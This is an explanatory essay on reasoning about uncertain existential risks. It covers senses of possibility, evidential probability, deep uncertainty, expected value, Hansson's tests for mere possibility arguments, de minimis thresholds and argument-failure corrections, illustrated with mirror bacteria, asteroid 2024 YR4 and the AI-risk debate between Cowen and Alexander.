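# How to reason about an existential risk that is real but not certain

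## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe is possible but not certain?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the term in essentially this way, and researchers have since applied it to asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Humanity has never gone through such an event, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. People therefore usually say that it "could happen", and much of the disagreement over what to do begins with what those words mean.

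Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons not to define the term simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is with premature extinction. Some outcomes that leave survivors also look about as bad. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves acknowledges that the boundary is vague, since the threshold might be the loss of 90% of the value of humanity's future, or only 50%. The classification also depends on a value judgement, because someone who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness may not regard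 extinction as enormously bad, but may still count the permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

### Hazard, probability and harm

The word "risk" has several meanings that an argument about catastrophe has to keep apart. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates three of them with smoking. Risk can mean an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk that smokers face. It can mean the cause of such an event, as when smoking is called a health risk. It can also mean a probability, as in the statement that the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. Professional risk analysts mostly use the word to mean the probability of an outcome multiplied by its badness, and decision theorists use it for a choice in which the chooser knows the probabilities.

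A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an asteroid, an experiment or a technology. How likely it is to cause harm and how much harm it would cause are separate questions. A huge asteroid whose orbit never comes near the Earth's could do enormous damage in a collision but has no chance of hurting anyone, while a winter cold is almost certain but does little harm. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "big" may agree on every fact, with one thinking of likelihood and the other of severity. Protective measures also address different parts of a risk. A ban on building a dangerous organism removes the hazard, a sealed laboratory makes escape less likely, and a stock of medicines reduces the harm only after the organism has escaped.

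### Five senses of "could happen"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences containing "cannot", each true for a different reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a fast enough plane. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows his innocence. "Could" has the same ambiguity, and five of its senses matter for catastrophes. Mirror bacteria are a useful example for all five, because whether they could cause a catastrophe depends on which sense is meant.

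Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their DNA and their proteins from the same hand. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made of the opposite forms. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why this alarms biologists: viruses, predators and immune systems recognise a bacterium largely by the shape of its molecules, and the wrong hand would not fit. Such an organism might spread through ecosystems almost unopposed and infect people, animals and plants. (Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so the primer does not come from a disinterested party.)

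The weakest sense of "possible" is logical possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consistency with the laws of logic. Neither "mirror bacteria wipe out humanity" nor "the Moon turns into butter tomorrow" contains a contradiction, so a decision-maker learns nothing from the fact that a catastrophe is logically possible.

Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. The butter is not physically possible, and neither is a ship that travels faster than light. The mirror bacterium clearly is. Its DNA would store information just as well as ordinary DNA, with the helix turning the other way, and its enzymes would carry out mirror-image versions of the same reactions.

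Whether anyone could make a mirror bacterium depends on technology, so the answer changes over time. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that the scientists who had raised the alarm thought it was impossible with current technology. Chemists have long been able to make short mirror molecules, and more recently they made a mirror version of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, is much harder to make, and nobody has yet built a living cell from its parts, mirror or natural. Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria are plausible within the next few decades. Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate ten to 30 years.

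In the fourth sense, a claim is epistemically possible for someone if that person's evidence, together with sound reasoning, does not rule it out. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains, this concerns how things may actually turn out to be, not how the world might have gone otherwise. What is possible in this sense varies from person to person and narrows as evidence comes in. In the case of mirror bacteria, Cooper and Sweere do not know whether the mixture of foreign substances in soil or water would poison a mirror cell. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) suggest that some of the estimated 99% of microbes that laboratories cannot grow might already be mirror organisms, in which case the living world may be able to cope with them. They stress that they have no evidence for this. Since neither a disaster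 nor a harmless outcome has been ruled out, the fact that nobody has ruled one out is not by itself a reason to favour it over the other.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, distinguishes a hypothesis that nobody has refuted from one that someone has done the work to check against everything else known and found consistent.

In the last and most demanding sense, an outcome is a real possibility when positive evidence gives some reason to take it seriously, beyond the failure to exclude it. Nobody has studied a mirror bacterium, but chemists have studied mirror molecules for decades. Cooper and Sweere report an experiment in which researchers could still recover a strand of mirror DNA from pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. They also point to people born with a defect in a single part of the immune system that a mirror bacterium would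 be expected to evade. These patients suffer severe infections early in life, and 40% or more die despite aggressive treatment. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* provides computational evidence that some drugs would bind less well.

There is evidence on the other side too. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of an amino acid of the "wrong" hand, and Imperiale and Casadevall note that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies against it. Some antibiotics have no handedness and should still work. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one scientist, Perrin, complained that the original warning didn't discuss in enough depth how the immune system could respond or the many drugs available.

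There is strong evidence that mirror molecules resist breakdown, weaker evidence on whether a whole mirror cell could find enough food outdoors, and the weakest evidence on whether the result would be extinction rather than a very bad epidemic. Serious harm from a hazard can therefore be a real possibility even when there is much less evidence that the hazard is existential. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that ignores such evidence and draws a practical conclusion only from the claim that something could happen.

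### The probability of something that happens only once

Positive evidence comes in degrees, which are usually expressed as probabilities. An evidential probability is the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim. For most purposes, Greaves writes, this is the confidence that a rational person with exactly that evidence would have. Evidential probability can apply to human extinction, which can happen only once, because it doesn't depend on how often an event occurs over many trials, as when a die lands on six in a sixth of many throws.

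The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how a catastrophe can be possible but not certain. Early observations were consistent with a range of orbits, some of which hit the Earth in 2032. According to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*, the probability of that collision rose to 3.1% before astronomers ruled it out. A 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice in February 2026, NASA (2026) announced that it would pass the Moon at a distance of 21,200 kilometres. The asteroid had been on course to miss both all along, and the probabilities changed only because astronomers learned more about its orbit.

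In such cases, it is normal for the probability of impact to rise before it falls. The asteroid's possible positions on the day form a long band with the Earth somewhere inside it. Each observation shortens the band, and while the Earth stays inside, it takes up a growing share of what is left, so the probability climbs. Once an observation rules out the part containing the Earth, the probability drops to nearly zero. The 3.1% was the right figure for the evidence available at the time, and the miss does not show that it was wrong.

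Asteroids are a favourable case, because astronomers know the laws of motion and can measure their own errors. For mirror bacteria, there is no equivalent set of orbits to count. Greaves holds that there is still a fact about how strongly the evidence supports a claim, though creatures with limited abilities may find it hard to work out. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always permits only one degree of confidence. If it permits several, two well-informed people can assign different probabilities to the same catastrophe without either making an error.

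### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists, following the economist Frank Knight, separate risk from uncertainty. In the version given by Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, people decide under risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. They decide under uncertainty when they do not know the probabilities, or know them too imprecisely. A bet at roulette is a decision under risk. Taking a new drug with unknown long-term effects is a decision under uncertainty. (This technical sense of "risk" is narrower than the one in "existential risk", which carries no promise that anybody knows the number.)

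Hansson argues that almost all decisions outside the casino are made under uncertainty, and that people who treat them as decisions under risk have chosen to simplify. This is true even when an expert gives an exact probability. Experts have been wrong before, and for an outsider the possibility that they are wrong again may make up most of the danger.

People may not even know what their options are, what consequences could follow, whether the experts deserve trust or how to value the outcomes. Hansson calls this "great uncertainty". His example in 2005 was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Critics feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, and enthusiasts looked forward to tiny devices that would clear arteries. No one knew whether any of these things was feasible or what it would look like. Hansson observed that each camp saw clearly how uncertain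 the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own. This condition is more commonly called deep uncertainty, where nobody can confidently state the probabilities or, sometimes, even list the possible outcomes. One response is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious threat can justify protective measures before scientists have established the harm.

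Some theorists would deny that the category is needed. Bayesian decision theory represents rational belief by assigning a definite probability to every statement about the world, which turns all uncertainty into risk. Evidential probability can seem to lead to the same result, because if evidence always supports a claim to some degree, there is always a number to assign. Hansson replies that nobody can maintain a web of probabilities for everything, and that people often do better with cruder attitudes such as "this will not happen" or "this may happen". Betz also objects that most Bayesian statisticians seem to admit that the starting probabilities, before any relevant data, involve a subjective choice. The dispute matters less in practice than it might appear to, because even if the correct number exists, a decision-maker who cannot find it is still in deep uncertainty.

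### Expected value and the range of low probabilities

When a usable probability exists, the standard way to combine it with the size of the harm is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise kills no one, the expected number of deaths is 800,000.

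(1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 800,000 expected deaths

The figure of 800,000 deaths is a weighted average of the two outcomes, neither of which would kill that number of people. It is useful for comparison: by this measure, the hazard is as bad as the certain death of 800,000 people, and a precaution that lowered its probability by a tenth would be worth 80,000 lives. The figure includes only people now living. Greaves attributes most of the loss in an existential catastrophe to the future that would no longer take place, and including that future makes the total far larger.

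People use the word "low" for a 1 in 10 chance of disaster and for chances many billions of times smaller. The table compares some of these chances, with the same 8 billion lives at stake in each.

| Probability | Roughly as likely as this many heads in a row | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 8 |
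| 1 in a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros) | 70 | 0.000000000008 |

At the top of the table, ordinary prudence is enough to justify acting, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 1 in 10 chance of crashing. At 1 in a million, the case for acting depends on multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, but the resulting 8,000 expected deaths would still justify a good deal of expense. At 1 in a sextillion, the present population adds almost nothing to the expected deaths. Reaching even one expected death would take at least a sextillion future lives, so the argument depends entirely on the size of the imagined future. A probability that small can also come only from a theory, and deserves no more trust than the theory does, whereas astronomers derived the 3.1% for 2024 YR4 from measurements.

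"Too unlikely to bother about" has the opposite problem, since it is reasonable in the last row but reckless in the first. Whether a general maxim is sound therefore depends on which row it is applied to. Imperiale and Casadevall write that if the escape of a mirror organism from a laboratory posed an existential risk, "even the remotest possibility" of an escape would have to be taken seriously. This is good advice for laboratories, because escapes are not remote possibilities. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. But the rule would be too demanding if applied to every remote possibility. Greaves gives the example of helping a stranger across the road. Helping could change who is later born and so lead to a permanent tyranny a century later, but not helping could do the same.

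## When does a bare possibility become a reason to act?

Deciding whether to act on an uncertain danger involves comparing the evidence for a catastrophe with the evidence for everything else that could happen instead. People who skip this step can go wrong in either direction. They may conclude that there is nothing to worry about because nobody knows what will happen, or that somebody has to prevent the catastrophe because it could happen.

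### "It is uncertain, so it will be fine"

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) named the complacent error in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an essay on artificial intelligence by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen's position was less simple than the name implies.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, wrote that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what those technologies would change. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, including AI destroying humanity. He also suspected that people become biased toward pessimism the longer they argue about AI, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a transformed world would hold together.

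Cowen did not conclude that AI was safe. He favoured work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had funded some of it. His argument for going ahead did not rest on ignorance alone. He thought that the stability most Americans had known all their lives was ending with or without AI, and that AI could help with other existential risks. The podcast summary in his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) adds the political point that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

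Alexander looked for a sound argument from uncertainty to safety and rejected three candidates, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. One candidate was that things that kill humanity are so rare that it takes strong evidence to expect one. But nobody has a record of alien starships to consult, and for AI people can choose whichever record suits them. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an ancestor species, and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time.

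Counting possible outcomes is an unreliable way to estimate the chance of extinction, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them. If extinction is one of a hundred outcomes, it gets a 1% chance, and adding another hundred stories about friendly aliens halves that estimate. The last candidate is the rule that a claim without proof counts as false, but the opposite claim may lack proof too. Alexander recalls doctors who told the public to relax because they found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people, though no studies showed that it couldn't.

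These are good replies, but they only remove reasons for thinking the danger is small. Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has the same defect he found in counting outcomes. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. At most one of "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will fly past" can be true, yet the rule gives them a total probability of 150%. He reached his 33% estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by thinking about the question at length, not by applying this rule.

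### Mere possibility arguments

Some thoughtful people also come close to the alarmed error. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson quotes Lin and Allhoff, who write on nanotechnology. They held that if a policy had even a bare possibility of leading to a war that killed millions, we would have to consider that possibility seriously. Considering a possibility is different from acting on it, but they added that it may be prudent to treat most imagined technologies as reasonable until someone proves otherwise.

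Hansson gives the mere possibility argument, which goes straight from "could" to "should", two forms that differ only in whether the imagined outcome is bad or good:

- Negative: A can lead to B. B would be bad. So nobody should do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B. B would be good. So somebody should do A.

If A is the development of nanotechnology, B might be a new means of mind control in the negative form and a tiny device that clears blocked arteries in the positive form.

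Some arguments of this kind succeed. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Do not pull the trigger. You never know, it can be loaded." There is no particular reason to think that it is loaded, yet the visitor should obviously put it down. He gives up nothing by doing so, and nobody can think of a comparable disaster that might follow from leaving the trigger alone. (The warning also draws on a good deal of knowledge about pistols. The same words about a banana would persuade no one.)

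The same reasoning fails as an argument for stopping research on nanodevices that would carry a drug to the organ that needs it and release it there. The devices could turn out to be severely toxic in a way that doctors would discover only after years of use. But they could also cure diseases better than any existing treatment, and stopping the research would forfeit those cures.

Anyone can produce mere possibility arguments without limit, because cause and effect are so complicated, and often chaotic, that almost any action could conceivably lead to something terrible or wonderful. A new medicine might have unforeseen lethal side effects, and almost anything a person does could start a quarrel that grows into a war. Doing nothing could end just as badly, as with Greaves's stranger at the roadside, so Hansson treats such possibilities as background uncertainty that people can leave out of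 most decisions.

The arguments raised in a public debate are a tiny sample of those people could have made. Hansson warns against acting only on the possibilities that others happen to have mentioned, and against noticing only those that favour one's own side. The sample is most likely to be lopsided when rich or passionate people have mobilised on only one side. Precautions can also remain in place after the reasons for them have gone. In the early 1980s, countries all over the world barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Good blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote in 2020.

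### Two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which of these arguments deserve attention. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could also have an opposite outcome. An argument against A on the grounds that it could lead to B fails if A could also lead to a good outcome that is at least as plausible as B and at least as urgent to achieve as B is to avoid. If the two are equally urgent, they cancel out. The reasoning becomes an argument for A only if the good outcome is more urgent.

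One fear about nanotechnology is that it will produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use for attack. A defender of the technology can answer that the same robots could gather intelligence, and that countries that know what their rivals are doing may be less likely to go to war. A critic can reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and the defender can respond that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open. He values the test because it forces both sides to state their assumptions, such as that better intelligence makes war less likely.

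An argument against doing A because it might lead to B fails the test of alternative causes if B, or something at least as urgent to avoid, is no less plausible when nobody does A. For example, critics feared that nanotechnology would open a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who do not. But any useful new technology could have that effect, including whichever one was funded instead, so the divide is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. The test applies equally to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make desalination cheap, but so might biotechnology, and without an outline of how either would do it, the possibility is not a reason to favour one over the other.

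Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth, and this fear led to a lawsuit to stop it. Hansson notes that a major reason for dismissing the fear is that particles from outer space already strike the planet with the same or higher energies. If such collisions could destroy the Earth, it would be in danger even without the collider.

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI uses both patterns. His claim that stability is ending anyway concerns alternative causes, and his claim that AI could help with other existential risks concerns alternative effects. Neither claim commits the safe uncertainty fallacy. To defeat the argument against AI, however, he would have to show that the dangers of going without it are at least as plausible as the dangers of having it, and at least as urgent to avoid, which "All the possibilities are distant" does not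 establish.

If the possible harm is human extinction, few ordinary benefits are as urgent as avoiding it, so an opponent of precaution has to argue that precaution could lead to something equally bad. Such arguments are easy to invent, since stopping almost any line of research could conceivably deprive humanity of the one discovery that would have saved it. The decision then depends on which possibility is more plausible, and someone who can't tell is supposed to treat the two as equal. Betz calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because fuller consideration will make them obsolete, and suggests that they may help people build better ones.

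### Five steps, applied to mirror bacteria

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a five-step procedure, which begins with a search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions. For example, the argument against making a mirror bacterium is that it could spread almost unopposed and kill everyone. But research on mirror cells might lead to new medicines, and it might also teach biologists how to stop a mirror bacterium that someone else had released.

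The next step is a scientific evaluation, which may refute some of the arguments or make them more specific. Evaluation ended the 1969 scare about "polywater", a supposed form of water that would convert all the natural water it touched and so end life on Earth. People proposed precautions, but the alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that the substance did not exist. Evaluation has made the worry about mirror bacteria more precise without refuting it. The pond-water experiment and the immune-deficient patients support parts of it, but nobody knows whether a whole mirror cell could live outdoors.

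The third step is to apply the two tests. New medicines are a real benefit, but not as urgent as avoiding extinction. A defence against someone else's mirror bacterium could be as urgent, but biologists can do much of that work with mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. The vaccine experiment with the "wrong-handed" coat of the anthrax bacterium needed no mirror cell. The alternative causes include ordinary germs, which can also start pandemics but could not get past so many defences at once. Imperiale and Casadevall's speculation that mirror microbes already exist would weaken the argument a good deal if there were evidence for it. The result also depends on who is deciding, because an international ban would change a great deal, but one laboratory that abstains may change little if others carry on.

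The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining arguments are. Hansson asks whether the hazard is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex, balanced systems. A self-reproducing organism new to every ecosystem is serious on all three counts. So was polywater, which was new and would have permanently replaced every ocean. These criteria identify harms that people could not contain or undo, but they don't measure how likely those harms are, so the scientific evaluation has to come earlier.

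The last step, described in Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), is to imagine various possible futures and look back at the decision from each, judging it by present values and by what people knew at the time. The decision-maker then chooses an option that is morally acceptable from all of them. Suppose that governments ban mirror cells and later learn that they would have been harmless. The ban delayed some medicines, but it was defensible on the evidence. Suppose instead that a laboratory builds a mirror cell and it escapes. The builders' decision is very hard to defend, because other scientists had given them a specific warning. In a third future, governments ban all mirror biology, and a hostile group then releases a mirror cell against which nobody has prepared. The option that looks acceptable from all three is to leave the cell unbuilt while continuing to study mirror molecules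 and possible defences. The procedure still depends on judgements about value and evidence, so someone who thinks the medicines are worth much more, or the evidence is much weaker, could reach another answer.

### Real possibilities and the de minimis threshold

That example relied mostly on scientific evaluation, and there is broad agreement that some evidence is necessary. Hopster (2021) writes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that all the scholars who work on the precautionary principle seem to agree that it covers only realistic threats. Its defenders are sometimes accused of wanting protection against every imaginable disaster, but Stephen Gardiner restricts it to outcomes that are in some appropriate sense "realistic", and Henry Shue speaks of an "anti-paranoia requirement".

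The level of probability or evidence below which people may ignore a risk is most commonly called the de minimis threshold. The phrase comes from the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2015) traces its use for risks to the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1980s. Many substances can in principle cause cancer, and the agency argued that it could disregard some of them because they were so unlikely to do so in the amounts people use. The paper gives the example of certain food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion. If all 8 billion people alive consumed them, the expected number of cancer cases would be less than 0.5.

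A 1 in 19 billion chance of extinction is less clearly negligible, especially to someone who counts future generations, and whether to discount such tiny probabilities is a separate question. For most existential hazards, though, nobody has a figure that precise to compare with a threshold. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle is meant for these cases, in which decision-makers lack probabilities or have good reason to distrust them. Calling an outcome realistic while having no idea of its probability seems contradictory. Hopster answers that the probabilities in such cases are unclear rather than absent. Any evidence that makes an outcome realistic also supports some probability for it, if only a rough range.

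Several kinds of evidence can turn a bare possibility into a reason to act. For a hazard that has never occurred, a known mechanism is perhaps the most useful. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism lacks one. Nobody has described a plausible way in which the vaccine could cause autism, and studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Science can't prove that the vaccine never causes autism, but Hansson remarks that, in the same sense, it is possible that autism comes from riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries, or that the vaccine protects against it. A mechanism also has to be consistent with the rest of science, since even the polywater scare had a mechanism of sorts.

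A precedent is strong evidence, but requiring one would exclude the risks of every new technology. It is more realistic to look for partial precedents, such as immune-deficient patients in the case of mirror bacteria. Hopster similarly suggests that past climate events can help people judge what the climate system is capable of.

Model results are another source of evidence. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, it could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. Scientists cannot say exactly when the collapse would become irreversible, but they have physical reasons to think such a point exists. A model result is stronger evidence when people understand the processes the model represents and independent lines of evidence agree with the result.

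Expert concern is the hardest consideration to weigh. Hopster includes the level and quality of expert agreement, and the philosopher Dominic Roser, whom he quotes, even counts scientists' tone of voice when they speak about climate dangers. Concern is mostly evidence that the experts have evidence, so it may mean a good deal to someone who has not seen their reasons, but someone who has already examined those reasons should not count the concern again. A hundred experts also add much less if they all rely on one experiment than if they reached their views separately.

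None of this gives an exact cut-off. Hopster concedes that the boundary may be vague and contested but thinks there are clear cases on either side. The fear that 5G telephone networks will ruin people's health falls below the cut-off, because it seems to have no credible scientific basis. Cowen calls extinction through AI a "distant possibility", which is too vague to place it on either side. Alexander complains that the phrase could mean 33%, or 5 to 10%, or 1%, and that it sounds like both an admission that the danger is real and a reason to ignore it.

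### Doubt about the probability itself

Even an exact estimate may not settle whether a risk is over the threshold, because the estimate may be wrong. Carter and Peterson ask how to combine a probability with doubt about that probability. They imagine that scientists put the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at 1 in a billion, but that there is only a 1% chance that this assessment is correct. The natural way to combine the numbers is to multiply them:

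0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000,000,000

The risk now appears a hundred times smaller than before, and it would shrink further if the scientists became even less sure. That is clearly the wrong result, since an unreliable assurance of safety is a reason for more caution. One could instead multiply the doubt by the chance that the substance is safe, which would make it look less safe, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer one calculation over the other.

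The alternative is to set separate thresholds for a risk's probability and for confidence in that estimate. Suppose a regulator ignores a risk only if its estimated probability is below 1 in a million and confidence in the estimate is at least 95%. The regulator would ignore a risk just under 1 in a million with 95.1% confidence, but not a risk of 1 in a trillion with 94.9% confidence. Such a small difference in confidence should not outweigh the fact that the second risk is about a million times less likely. Carter and Peterson conclude that defenders of the precautionary principle face a dilemma that may recur endlessly, because people can also be unsure how confident they are.

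Hopster replies that multiplying is correct as long as the outcome stays fixed. In his view, Carter and Peterson have in mind cases where doubt means something worse might happen. His example is a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. If the forecast is poorly supported, the sea might rise further, and people should be more cautious. But if scientists have already allowed for that doubt and concluded that the realistic worst case is one to two metres, weaker evidence for that worst case makes it less likely to count as a real possibility, as multiplication implies.

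This reply is right about evidence for danger, but it does not solve the puzzle. In the cancer example, the outcome is already fixed, since the person either gets cancer from the substance or does not. Only the probability might be worse than expected. Hopster's North Sea example also avoids the difficulty, because it starts from an estimate that already includes the doubt, so multiplying by the doubt again would count it twice.

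The trouble with multiplying is that it gives only part of the answer, namely the chance that the assessment is correct and the harm happens anyway. One must add the chance that the assessment is wrong and the harm happens. Suppose that if the scientists are wrong, the chance of cancer is 1 in a million:

(0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.99 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The estimated risk is now about a thousand times larger than the original, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the scientists are wrong. Both intuitions seemed right because doubting an estimate usually raises the estimated risk if the original was reassuring and lowers it if the original was alarming.

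Hopster's method can still show that a risk is a real possibility, but it can't show that it isn't. The product can't exceed the full probability, because it omits the chance that the event happens even if the model is wrong. If a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, and the model has an even chance of being right, the overall chance is at least 9%, which is plainly a real possibility. A product below the threshold doesn't settle the question, because the omitted part may be large. To dismiss a risk, someone has to estimate how likely it would be if the reassuring analysis were wrong, and often nobody knows.

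### Worse harms and weaker evidence

Many defenders of precaution hold that once a possibility is over the threshold, the evidence needed for action depends on how much harm it could do. The greater the catastrophe, the less evidence it takes to justify a given precaution, a relationship Hopster calls inverse linkage. His example is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If there are good grounds for taking seriously the worry that it would cause a catastrophe, even limited evidence should be enough to hold back its use, and its supporters may have to show that it is safe.

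Critics object that someone could use inverse linkage to justify precautions against anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Hopster answers that a scenario must first reach the threshold, however much harm it involves. Opponents of 5G, for example, cannot make up for a lack of evidence by describing worse diseases. The drawback is that an extinction scenario just below the threshold justifies no precautions, while one just above it may justify expensive measures on little evidence. This gives people on both sides a strong reason to argue about where a case falls.

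Carter and Peterson raise a different problem, that the people involved may disagree about how bad the harm would be. If a building project in Alaska threatens a species of salmon, an environmental regulator may consider the loss severe and ask for little evidence before stopping the work, while the construction company may consider it minor and demand much more. If the most worried person always decides, the standard of evidence will be too low in almost every case. If everyone's view counts equally, the average standard may stay much the same however bad the damage would actually be. The problem is smaller for extinction, which would kill everyone involved, though people still disagree about how much worse the loss of future generations makes it.

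The kind of action also matters, because funding research needs less justification than imposing a worldwide ban. Hopster suggests that further investigation may be the right precaution when the evidence is preliminary, but that it will not help much when the uncertainty comes from the nature of the system itself. Scientists can learn a good deal about mirror bacteria from molecules that do not reproduce, but they could not safely test whether a living mirror cell would survive outdoors, because they would have to release one.

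## How far can an estimate of the probability be trusted?

In the cancer example, a risk of 1 in a billion rose to nearly 1 in a million once the chance that the scientists had made an error was included. The same can happen with calculations about the end of the world, because a team that finds a catastrophe extremely unlikely may have made a mistake, and the chance of that is usually far larger than the chance the team calculated. For many existential risks, nobody has calculated a probability, and people rely instead on humanity's record of survival, diagrams of how a system could fail, or the opinions of experts.

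### When a calculation finds almost no risk

Suppose scientists report that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that adopting this figure would be naive, because it holds only if the scientists' argument is sound.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The scientists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but a decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. These cases cover everything and cannot both occur, so their probabilities add up:

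P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

In the example, the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Even if there were a flaw, the chance of the catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000.

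(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The corrected probability is about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from argument failure, the case in which the reasoning behind the estimate is unsound. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report. Even if the scientists had reported a probability of one in a trillion, or had declared the catastrophe impossible, the corrected figure would still be about one in a million.

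The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very low. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001%, but it would barely have changed astronomers' 3.1% estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth.

Ord and colleagues roughly estimate how often arguments are flawed from retractions in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. The raw rate is about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a loose guide. Many flawed papers are never retracted, which makes the rate too low, but physicists may err less often than medical researchers, and a safety report on a famous experiment gets more checking than an ordinary paper.

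### Errors of theory, model and calculation

A risk assessment usually begins with a general theory, applies it to the case through a model, and then works out the numbers. For an asteroid, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation gives the chance of a collision. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and the model (M) are both adequate for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct:

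P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was wrong, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. In the nineteenth century he calculated that a hot planet would take 20 to 40 million years to cool to the Earth's present temperature. The Earth is more than a hundred times older than that. His theory left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, because nobody at the time knew that radioactivity existed.

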